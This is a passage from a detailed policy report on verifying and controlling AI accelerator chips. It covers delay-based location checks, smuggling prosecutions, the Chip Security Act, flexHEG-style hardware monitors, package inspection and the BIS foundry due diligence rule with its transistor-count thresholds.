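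The time the chip takes to sign matters more, because each millisecond that the verifier can't rule out as travel time adds 100 km to the radius. Cryptographers have designed "distance-bounding" protocols for this problem, in which the device replies very quickly and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how close the border is. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 20 ms over fibre cannot be in mainland China. If the signal travelled at the speed of radio, the limit would be about 13 ms. Data centres in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, should pass easily. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within 1.3 ms to show that it is not in China. Using several landmarks in different directions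 would narrow the area where the chip could be, but a delay test will always be weakest near borders.

A failure to answer is harder to interpret, because the chip could be in China, in a box waiting for installation, or in a secure data centre with no outside connection. The method lets an honest holder prove that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot find a stolen one. It also fails if someone extracts the private key and copies it to a computer next to the landmark, which is one reason designers are interested in tamper-resistant enclosures.

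### Tools already in use

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Reuters reported at the time that customers choose whether to install the software, which estimates location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. A smuggler will not install it, but if a large buyer refused to, a government could ask why.

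Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly put ordinary trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to be diverted. Such trackers can help build a criminal case, but they follow the box rather than the chips inside it, and only until someone finds them.

### Where smugglers obtained their chips

In the best-documented cases, the chips went missing after a legitimate sale, usually inside finished servers. In the largest case, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending China $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report.

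The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes another prosecution announced that month, over a plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, several times the price of a single GPU but roughly the price of an eight-GPU server, so the 600 items were probably servers. If the $2.5 billion in the larger case was all for servers at that price, it would cover about 8,800 of them, containing some 70,000 GPUs. That is about three-quarters of the 94,000 packages a plant would have to hide in the earlier example of a 1% gap.

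Defendants in one case allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner. Anyone who counted boxes or read serial numbers could have concluded that nothing was missing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Public Trust Tracker found no public charges as of December 1, 2026. A week later, Holt (2026) reported in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* that an executive who had worked with the company had been charged. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

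Nvidia's position has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had "sources of leakages" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

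Prosecutors mostly look at shipments, so these cases may understate losses inside factories. But most smuggling probably does involve servers, because a buyer can switch on a complete machine, while a bare package is useless without a suitable board, power supply and cooling. The main known exception happened earlier in production, when TSMC made dies for a customer that hid who they were for.

### What a packaging record would have changed

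A record made at the packaging plant would not have stopped any of these server shipments, because the chips were properly made, counted and sold, and every entry up to the first buyer could have been true. Nvidia and the server makers presumably have much of this information already, since they honour warranties by serial number.

Investigators who found a server in Shenzhen with its labels removed could have read the GPUs' keys, looked up the packages in the record and identified the first buyer. Without a record of later sales, they would have had to trace the chips from that buyer by ordinary police methods, but they would have known which invoices to ask for. The record would also have helped an auditor at the warehouse with the dummy servers, because an empty case cannot sign a random number and a working server of some other kind would have had the wrong key.

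Most of the benefit would come from later entries. If BIS had required every large overseas buyer to have its chips answer a landmark once a month, a missing consignment of thousands of servers would have shown up within weeks as thousands of missed replies. That check requires a list of keys for the chips that should reply, which enrolment at the packaging plant provides. But a chip designer could compile the list from its own test records, so a government needs to begin at the packaging plant only if it distrusts the designer.

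Neither the record nor the ping would detect a Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips would be at their registered location.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on March 26, 2026, but it was not law as of early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that might go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head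 of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of them will pass at up to 65%.

The most detailed recent wording is in an amendment that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on June 28. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It covers data-centre products under 3A090 and related codes. The mechanism could be any of the following:

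- periodic audits or stocktaking at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- some other method that Commerce finds convincing.

These options differ greatly in strength. The company making the statement must also certify that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal, so the evidence comes from the holder. Audits are stronger, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a holder with enough warning can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

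Rehman also compares the March 2026 text with the original. The June amendment kept the longer deadlines and loosened the wording in two places.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| How far they must go | | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as Commerce's own recommendations support |
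| Reporting failed checks to BIS | Required within 180 days | Final rule must include it | Final rule may include it |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If Congress passed the June wording in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about the end of 2030.

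The amendment would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because a future treaty could use it. Huizenga's text has little about packaging plants. It does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware, or to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that fabricate chips without designing them, such as TSMC. However, if a chip is bound for a foreign country, Commerce could require anyone involved in its "manufacture" to supply information for the record. That might be enough to obtain a packager's list of components, if US law applies to the packager.

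Chips inside the United States are exempt, so a smuggler could buy servers for a data centre in Texas and export them with no mechanism installed. Nvidia might prevent this by putting the same firmware on every chip, since maintaining two versions costs money, but the amendment would not require it to.

### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Fleet Intelligence supports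 Foster on the basic technology. The association has a better case that the requirements are "untested," since a tool that works for willing customers may not work against one who is trying to cheat.

Estimates of the cost are incomplete. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on the bill from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That figure excludes companies' spending, and is less than a tenth of the value of the 600 servers in one smuggling case. Pings should be cheap for chips that already have keys, because the main expense is the landmark servers and the staff who follow up missed replies. On-site audits cost far more per chip, especially at small sites. The number of chips involved is small by the industry's standards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*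 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made as of 2023.

Chip companies also fear that foreign customers will buy less if American chips report on them. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress that better verification would instead speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, though they acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. The bill's original text, reproduced on congress.wiki, similarly promised looser controls and larger shipments for partner countries. O'Gara and colleagues think verification could at least avoid the need to extend controls to more countries, but they doubt that governments would lift existing controls without extremely high confidence in it. A customer in Malaysia might accept tracking in return for a faster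 licence, but a customer that already gets its chips without delay gains nothing from it.

Privacy objections apply more to the registry than to the ping. A ping shows that a chip is working and roughly where it is, but not what it is computing. A complete registry would show how many accelerators each cloud company had and how quickly it was adding more, information its competitors would pay for. It would also give an attacker a list of the world's most valuable data centres. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs the stronger mechanisms, and to allow for countries whose laws restrict the export of data.

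Security is also a diplomatic problem, because foreign governments may not believe assurances about code they cannot inspect. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. The amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, though any new firmware can have flaws.

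Supporters and critics also differ over how secure the system needs to be. Ansari argues that it should reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to break into. That standard seems reasonable for smuggling on the scale of the March cases. Extracting the key from one GPU in a laboratory may be possible, but a smuggler with 8,800 servers would have to do it some 70,000 times, damaging some of the chips, or find a firmware flaw that works on all of them.

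## Building monitoring hardware into the package

A location check can show that an accelerator is in Johor, but not whether someone is using it to train a frontier model. A government would need a trustworthy record of the computation to determine that. In principle, developers could produce one in software, with cryptographic proofs. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that such proofs still require far too much computation for AI workloads, and that less demanding methods are easy to tamper with unless they rely on protected hardware. Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function built into a chip or its enclosure to support this kind of monitoring.

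### On the die, in the package or on the board

The designer of the logic die decides most of what a monitor can measure. The counters that record arithmetic operations, the memory controllers, and any circuit that could stop the processor are all inside that die, so a packager can't add them later. A packager can add a security chiplet (a small die beside the processors), install cryptographic keys at final test, or build in sensors that show whether anyone has opened the package. Board and server makers can fit a monitoring network card or seal the machine in a case.

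A security chiplet would store keys, check data entering and leaving the processor, and sign reports. But it can observe only the traffic that the compute dies send through it, so the designer has to route their connections through the chiplet. The designer should also make the dies unable to start without the right chiplet. Otherwise a company that obtained dies before packaging could have them packaged without one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that this kind of diversion is harder if the monitor is on the main die, because the same mask prints both.

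In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) object that a security chiplet may come from an untrusted factory. They would instead put the monitor in the interposer, which every message between dies has to cross. This requires an "active" interposer, one with transistors, but a trusted domestic plant could make it on an old 65- or 90-nanometre process. In their 64-core processor design, the checks reduce performance by about 4% on average. But they are concerned with a malicious die from another supplier, not an owner who has the whole machine in a laboratory. The idea also fits current accelerators poorly. Blackwell's CoWoS-L interposer contains only a few small pieces of silicon, which leaves much less room for circuits.

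Cryptographic keys are the cheapest addition, though they only authenticate a chip's reports and don't measure anything. Ideally the chip generates its own private key and the tester records only the public key. If the test company supplies the private key, it could keep a copy and later forge the chip's reports. For an agreement between rivals, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare them.

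A manufacturer can detect when someone opens the package by embedding a fine conducting mesh around the chip and monitoring the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if the mesh is cut. This monitoring needs a battery to keep working while the chip is unplugged. Alternatively, the chip can derive its cryptographic key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This method needs no battery, but reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

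The package is a good place for a seal because nobody repairs the inside of a package. A sealed rack would be much harder to maintain, since each repair would mean breaking the seal. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, equivalent to about 9% of chips a year, a rack of 72 GPUs would have six or seven faults annually. Heat makes sealing a package difficult. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a sealing mesh between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well.

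| Place | What a monitor there can observe | Who would have to change their product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Instructions, counters and memory | Chip designer, foundry | Outsiders can't easily inspect it |
| Security chiplet | Traffic that the die sends through it | Chip designer, chiplet maker, packager, tester | Diverted dies may work without it |
| HBM base die | Contents of memory | Memory makers, chip designer | Current HBM has little or no programmable logic |
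| Network card or board | Traffic leaving the server, some memory | Card or server maker, data-centre operator | Easier to remove or bypass |

### How flexHEG would work

The most detailed proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An early sketch, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggested that instructions pass through a compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader design in which a guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

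The guarantee processor would ideally sit where data enters and leaves the accelerator, a position Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. Before a job starts, the developer declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates an encryption key and sends it only to the approved recipients, so no other chip can read the traffic. This produces a reliable list of the chips working together, which matters because one chip's share of a huge training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication.

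While the job runs, the guarantee processor can draw on network traffic, the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, performance counters and power use. It can also repeat a small random part of the calculation to check that the accelerator did what the developer declared. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about as much computing power for this check as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip.

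Adding up the chips' counters can overstate the number of operations behind a model, because some operations may be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In flexHEG, every message carries a log with a separate entry for each chip, and the recipient keeps the highest figure for each, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

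A developer could still cheat by bringing in a half-trained model from an earlier run and calling it training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor vouch for large amounts of outside data, or that the system hold the data back for some months. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay was three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

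At the end, the guarantee processor signs a certificate showing, for example, that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The developer doesn't have to reveal the exact number or anything about the model's design.

The same hardware could enforce rules as well as check compliance. It could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop the accelerator if the owner had not installed an authorised update within, say, three months. Several governments could hold signing keys, and an update would be valid only if enough of them had signed it.

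Verifying past use and enforcing limits on future use require different enclosures. For verification, tampering only has to leave marks that an inspector will find. For enforcement, the enclosure has to respond to tampering immediately by erasing the keys and permanently disabling the chip. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about being caught could remove the monitor and keep using the chip.

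### What exists so far

Developers have built several of the parts separately, mostly for other purposes.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by power use | Prototype |
| Encryption and signed reports from a GPU | Available; in April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work across several servers |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | Four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest US certification in April 2025, but accelerators would need a different shape and much more cooling |
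| Operation counting across a cluster | Design on paper |
| Complete flexHEG device | No working prototype |

Nvidia's encryption is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. They can't say what this would cost per device, the figure that matters most to a government worried about thousands of chips.

In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Of the three functions most relevant here, location checks are the closest to use and metering is the furthest from it.

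| Function | Possible in the near term | Needs more research |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Signal-delay checks in software | Hardware that strongly resists tampering |
| Licensing | Signed reports from existing secure hardware | Circuits that slow or stop a chip when its licence expires |
| Use metering | | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip |

Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. For metering, Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are there for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are useful mainly when the owner cooperates. Another design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the die, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could hold all the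 protections they would need.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years. If designers began in December 2026, those older chips would become obsolete for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. A chiplet might shorten the design work, but it would not shorten the 2.7–3.9 years that follow.

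For a faster start, Petrie and Aarne, the main proponents of flexHEG, recommend beginning with the network card rather than the package, because outside companies can modify the card and operators can replace it. They outline a programme costing $10–100 million, with tasks totalling roughly 40–90 person-years, and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing data centres.

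### What a security chiplet would cost

Dividing Blackwell's total area and power equally among its 192 processing units gives about 9 square millimetres of silicon and 6 watts per unit. A guarantee processor with the performance of one unit would be several times larger if made on an older process, but still small compared with two full-size compute dies.

Enlarging the interposer may be a bigger problem than adding the chiplet. A chiplet that fits into a gap between the existing parts uses almost no packaging capacity. But if the interposer has to be a millimetre longer and wider, each wafer in the earlier example will hold 14 packages instead of 16, a loss of 12.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a 1–2% cost increase in ordinary circumstances and about 5% to satisfy a regulation. With CoWoS already in short supply, few designers would accept the larger interposer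 voluntarily.

The heat a monitoring chiplet adds depends on which connection it monitors. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting an H100's link to the rest of the server would take about 0.5% of its computing power, compared with 3% for the links between GPUs and 11% for the connection to HBM. On a 1,200-watt chip, the same fractions would be about 6, 40 and 135 watts. Dedicated circuits should use less power, but the order would be the same. This weakens the case for putting monitoring hardware in the package, because only hardware there can intercept the HBM connection, which takes the most power to monitor. A network card can already cover much of the traffic that takes less.

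Yield loss would come mostly from attaching another part. If the chiplet or its bumps ruined one package in 200, a plant making 9.4 million packages a year would lose 47,000, each with two good compute dies and eight good memory stacks. For an active interposer, the standard estimate of yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area that contains transistors and $D$ is the number of defects per unit area. An interposer of 55 by 54 mm has an area of 29.7 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an assumed figure, only 5% of interposers would work if transistors covered the whole area. In the design by Williams and colleagues they cover just 2.68% of it, which would raise the yield to 92%. The packager could also test the interposers before attaching anything expensive.

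Adding a new part to the package means new reliability tests. One common test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and a failure means changing the design and starting again. Adding a chiplet to an existing product could plausibly take six months to a year. Adding it to the next generation would cause less delay, because that package needs testing anyway.

Putting the monitor in the package doesn't reduce the number of firms that have to agree. To build it into the logic dies of the four leading US designers, a government would need agreement from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and TSMC. To add it as a chiplet, the government would need the same five firms, plus the chiplet's maker and any OSAT that attaches or tests the modules.

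The logic die is therefore the better place to meter use. A chiplet is more attractive when governments don't trust the die's designer, because a separate company could publish the chiplet's full design, make it on an older process that is easier to inspect, and sell the same part for several brands of accelerator.

### Checking sampled packages against a reference design

A published design is reassuring only if the factory followed it. Inspectors could check randomly selected finished packages against the design, using the same kinds of tools that factories use to find defects.

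X-rays can show how many dies and memory stacks a package contains, so they can reveal an extra or missing part. They are much less useful for inspecting the fine wiring. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned an Nvidia P100, an older GPU in a CoWoS package, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres and could not make out the wiring layers in the interposer. They advise that a feature should be two to three times the size of the resolution. In their simulation, the resolution under production-line conditions was about 7 micrometres, so the smallest feature an inspector could check would be 14–21 micrometres across, about the size of a microbump.

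Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound through the package, usually under water, and record the echoes. Even a very thin layer of air reflects the sound strongly, so the method is good at finding gaps where layers have separated. This could help show that someone had lifted a lid or die and glued it back, but it can't show what a circuit does.

Among these tools, only electron microscopes can resolve individual logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers build chips from, and the inspector must strip down and destroy the chip to use them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment in which one group of researchers introduced 40 differences between four chips and their design files, and another group looked for them in electron-microscope images. The second group found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced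 of the four.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method, which compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell, and found every alteration. But when they looked for cells that an informed attacker would choose, they found five pairs in the 28-nanometre library that had different functions but looked identical, and one such pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. In a computer-simulated design, swapping two or three lookalike cells was enough to disable the access controls of a small processor.

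Better microscopes might separate some of these pairs, at considerable cost. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid the ambiguous cells, which adds little area. Designers of a guarantee processor made on an old process could follow that rule from the start. Dorschel and colleagues' results don't cover any process close to the 3-nanometre one used for Rubin, and Nvidia would have to give inspectors its confidential layout before they could compare it with the chip.

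Because the method destroys the chip, inspectors have to rely on samples. If a factory has altered a fraction $f$ of its packages and imaging reveals an altered one with probability $d$, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-fd)}$$

With perfect imaging ($d=1$) and 9.4 million packages a year, the results are:

| Share altered | Packages altered | Samples needed |
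|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 9,400 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 940 | about 30,000 |

At a detection rate of 37 in 40, the middle figure rises only to about 3,240. But if the alteration is invisible, $d$ is zero and no number of samples will reveal it.

Server prices in the smuggling cases suggest that a packaged accelerator costs at most about $35,000, so destroying 3,000 of them would cost up to $105 million a year before any laboratory work. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds that such analysis requires special facilities, skilled staff and a lot of time per device, which is why most buyers settle for functional tests. Inspectors could save money by examining security chiplets before assembly, when each is worth little, but the factory could then swap the remaining chiplets before attaching them. *Infra-Red,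 In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes this gap between checking and use as a problem for all existing chip inspection methods.

The samples must also be random. A factory with a second set of masks could alter only part of a batch, so a few good chips are weak evidence about the rest, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. The manufacturer should hand over the whole batch before the inspector chooses the samples. Even then, sampling protects only against large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking the limits on training would take many compromised chips, but that stealing a powerful model might take just one.

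### Whether the monitor would itself be a weakness

A processor that can read an accelerator's memory and stop it from working is an obvious target for spies and saboteurs. Adding it as a chiplet also brings another supplier into the package. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) warns that multi-die designs increase the number of parties a buyer has to trust and the number of connections someone could tamper with or monitor. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture than by attacking individual chips, because a backdoor could affect a whole production run.

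Supporters reply that buyers already take much of this risk. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10–40 small management processors, including one with full access to the chip's memory controllers. The designs of these processors are generally secret, so an open monitor could be easier to trust. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) requires the design to have no covert surveillance channels, and cites a US military research programme as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. But that evidence covers only software, and Aarne and Petrie concede that physical defences are much harder to verify mathematically. They also mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, so publishing the design may not be enough to satisfy China.

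Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the accelerator would run only if their outputs matched. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor to approve a forbidden job. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. But either side could shut the accelerator down by making its processor's output differ. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, if the blocs could find a supplier they both trusted.

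The danger of sabotage also depends on what the monitor can do. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but this separation doesn't protect an owner whose licence isn't renewed. Designers could guarantee a minimum level of performance that no update could remove, but then nobody could patch a security flaw in that permanent part without the owner's cooperation. A monitor that only signs reports avoids the problem, though an attacker might still use it to read confidential data.

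## Using the packaging step to enforce chip export controls

Nobody has yet built a complete monitor of this kind into an accelerator, but BIS already uses packaging plants for a simpler check. Since January 2025, it has let foundries use a trusted packager's statement of how many transistors a finished chip contains to show that a customer's order is not for a restricted AI chip. BIS adopted this arrangement after a weaker warning system failed to stop TSMC from making dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

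### The 2023 warning sign

The US controls of October 2022 defined restricted AI chips by their performance, which a foundry can't easily check when another company has designed the chip. In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a simpler sign to look for, Red Flag 19. If the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the foundry had to suspect that it needed a licence, whatever the customer said about the product's performance. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, just above the threshold.

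A red flag requires the foundry to ask who will use the chip and for what, but it does not prohibit the sale. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the foundry has to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges two weaknesses in this approach. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits, and a foundry that ships bare dies may never learn what the customer's packager does with them. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company combine it with more dies and memory.

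### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

US rules had effectively barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment company Bitmain. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

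In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Fourteen were listed under China and two under Singapore.

CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies per package, so two million dies would be enough for a million processors. CSIS said about three-quarters of them were surviving packaging, which would leave roughly 750,000, about eight times the 94,000 packages in the earlier example of a 1% gap.

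TSMC's own records could not have revealed the diversion, because TSMC had made the dies for a customer it thought was legitimate. Packaging records might have revealed it, because a designer that buys two million large dies should be able to name the company that packaged them and say what the products were. Nobody required Sophgo to do so, and the diversion was discovered only because a laboratory opened the finished product.

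### The December 2024 controls on HBM

Huawei also needed memory to put beside the dies. On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted exports of HBM to China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export rules). The control covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

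An HBM4 stack transfers roughly 2,000 gigabytes per second and covers about 121 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is around 17 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. GDDR7, the memory used in recent graphics cards, has a density of less than 1. The limit therefore separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin, and a supplier could not avoid it by making a slightly slower stack.

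The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Whether the package needs a licence then depends on the processor's performance. This exclusion is sensible for ordinary products, but it lets buyers obtain HBM by buying it packaged with a weak chip. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that buyers in China had done this. It reported that a packager in Taiwan attached HBM to cheap 16-nanometre dies with low-temperature solder, which let the buyers remove the memory and reuse it. An inspector who checked only transistor counts would have approved those packages.

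BIS gave suppliers until December 31, 2024 to comply, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung used the time to ship 7 million HBM stacks. In January 2025, BIS expanded its definition of advanced memory dies to include any with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. HBM makers need thousands of these vertical connections to stack the dies, so a Chinese memory company can't avoid the definition by using an older process.

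### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule on January 16, 2025, and required companies to comply from January 31. The rule applies to "front-end fabricators," meaning foundries such as TSMC, and to companies that package and test chips for others. If a logic die uses a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or non-planar transistors, the company must start by presuming that it is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a, the strictest category of 3A090.

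The company can rebut the presumption in any of three ways, by relying on the designer, on the foundry's own packaging or on an approved packager. In the original version of the rule, the decision works like this:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the die use a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or non-flat transistors? | Presume that it is a controlled AI chip and continue | The presumption does not apply |
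| Has an approved or authorised designer stated that its performance is below the 3A090.a limits? | Presumption rebutted | Continue |
| Did the foundry package it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and does it attest that the transistor count is below the limit? | Presumption rebutted | Continue |
| Did an approved packager package it, and does that company attest that the count is below the limit? | Presumption rebutted | Treat it as a controlled AI chip |

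A company that can't rebut the presumption may still ship the chip, but it needs a licence for any destination where 3A090.a requires one, including China. A customer's own assurance is not enough to rebut the presumption unless BIS recognises the customer as an approved or authorised designer.

The designer's statement concerns performance itself. Total processing performance (TPP) combines the speed of the arithmetic with the size of the numbers:

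$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length of the inputs in bits. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres.

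BIS says it did not ask foundries to check these figures for every customer because a design file does not readily reveal how fast a chip will be, and the foundry's contract may forbid it from analysing the file. But the foundry knows which process it used and can get the transistor count from the packager. BIS wanted measures that someone other than the customer could verify, even if they tracked AI performance less closely.

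### How to count the transistors

The limits depend on whether the package contains HBM and, if it does not, on the year of export.

| Year of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting error. BIS presumably meant the 35-billion-transistor limit to last two years, but on a literal reading the limit falls back to 30 billion in 2028. The higher limits for chips without HBM allow for growth in the transistor counts of ordinary processors. Apple's M4, a tablet and laptop processor from 2024, already has 28 billion transistors.

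Nobody has to count real transistors. A foundry or packager can multiply the area of each die by the greatest number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then add up the results:

$$T = \sum_j \rho_j A_j$$

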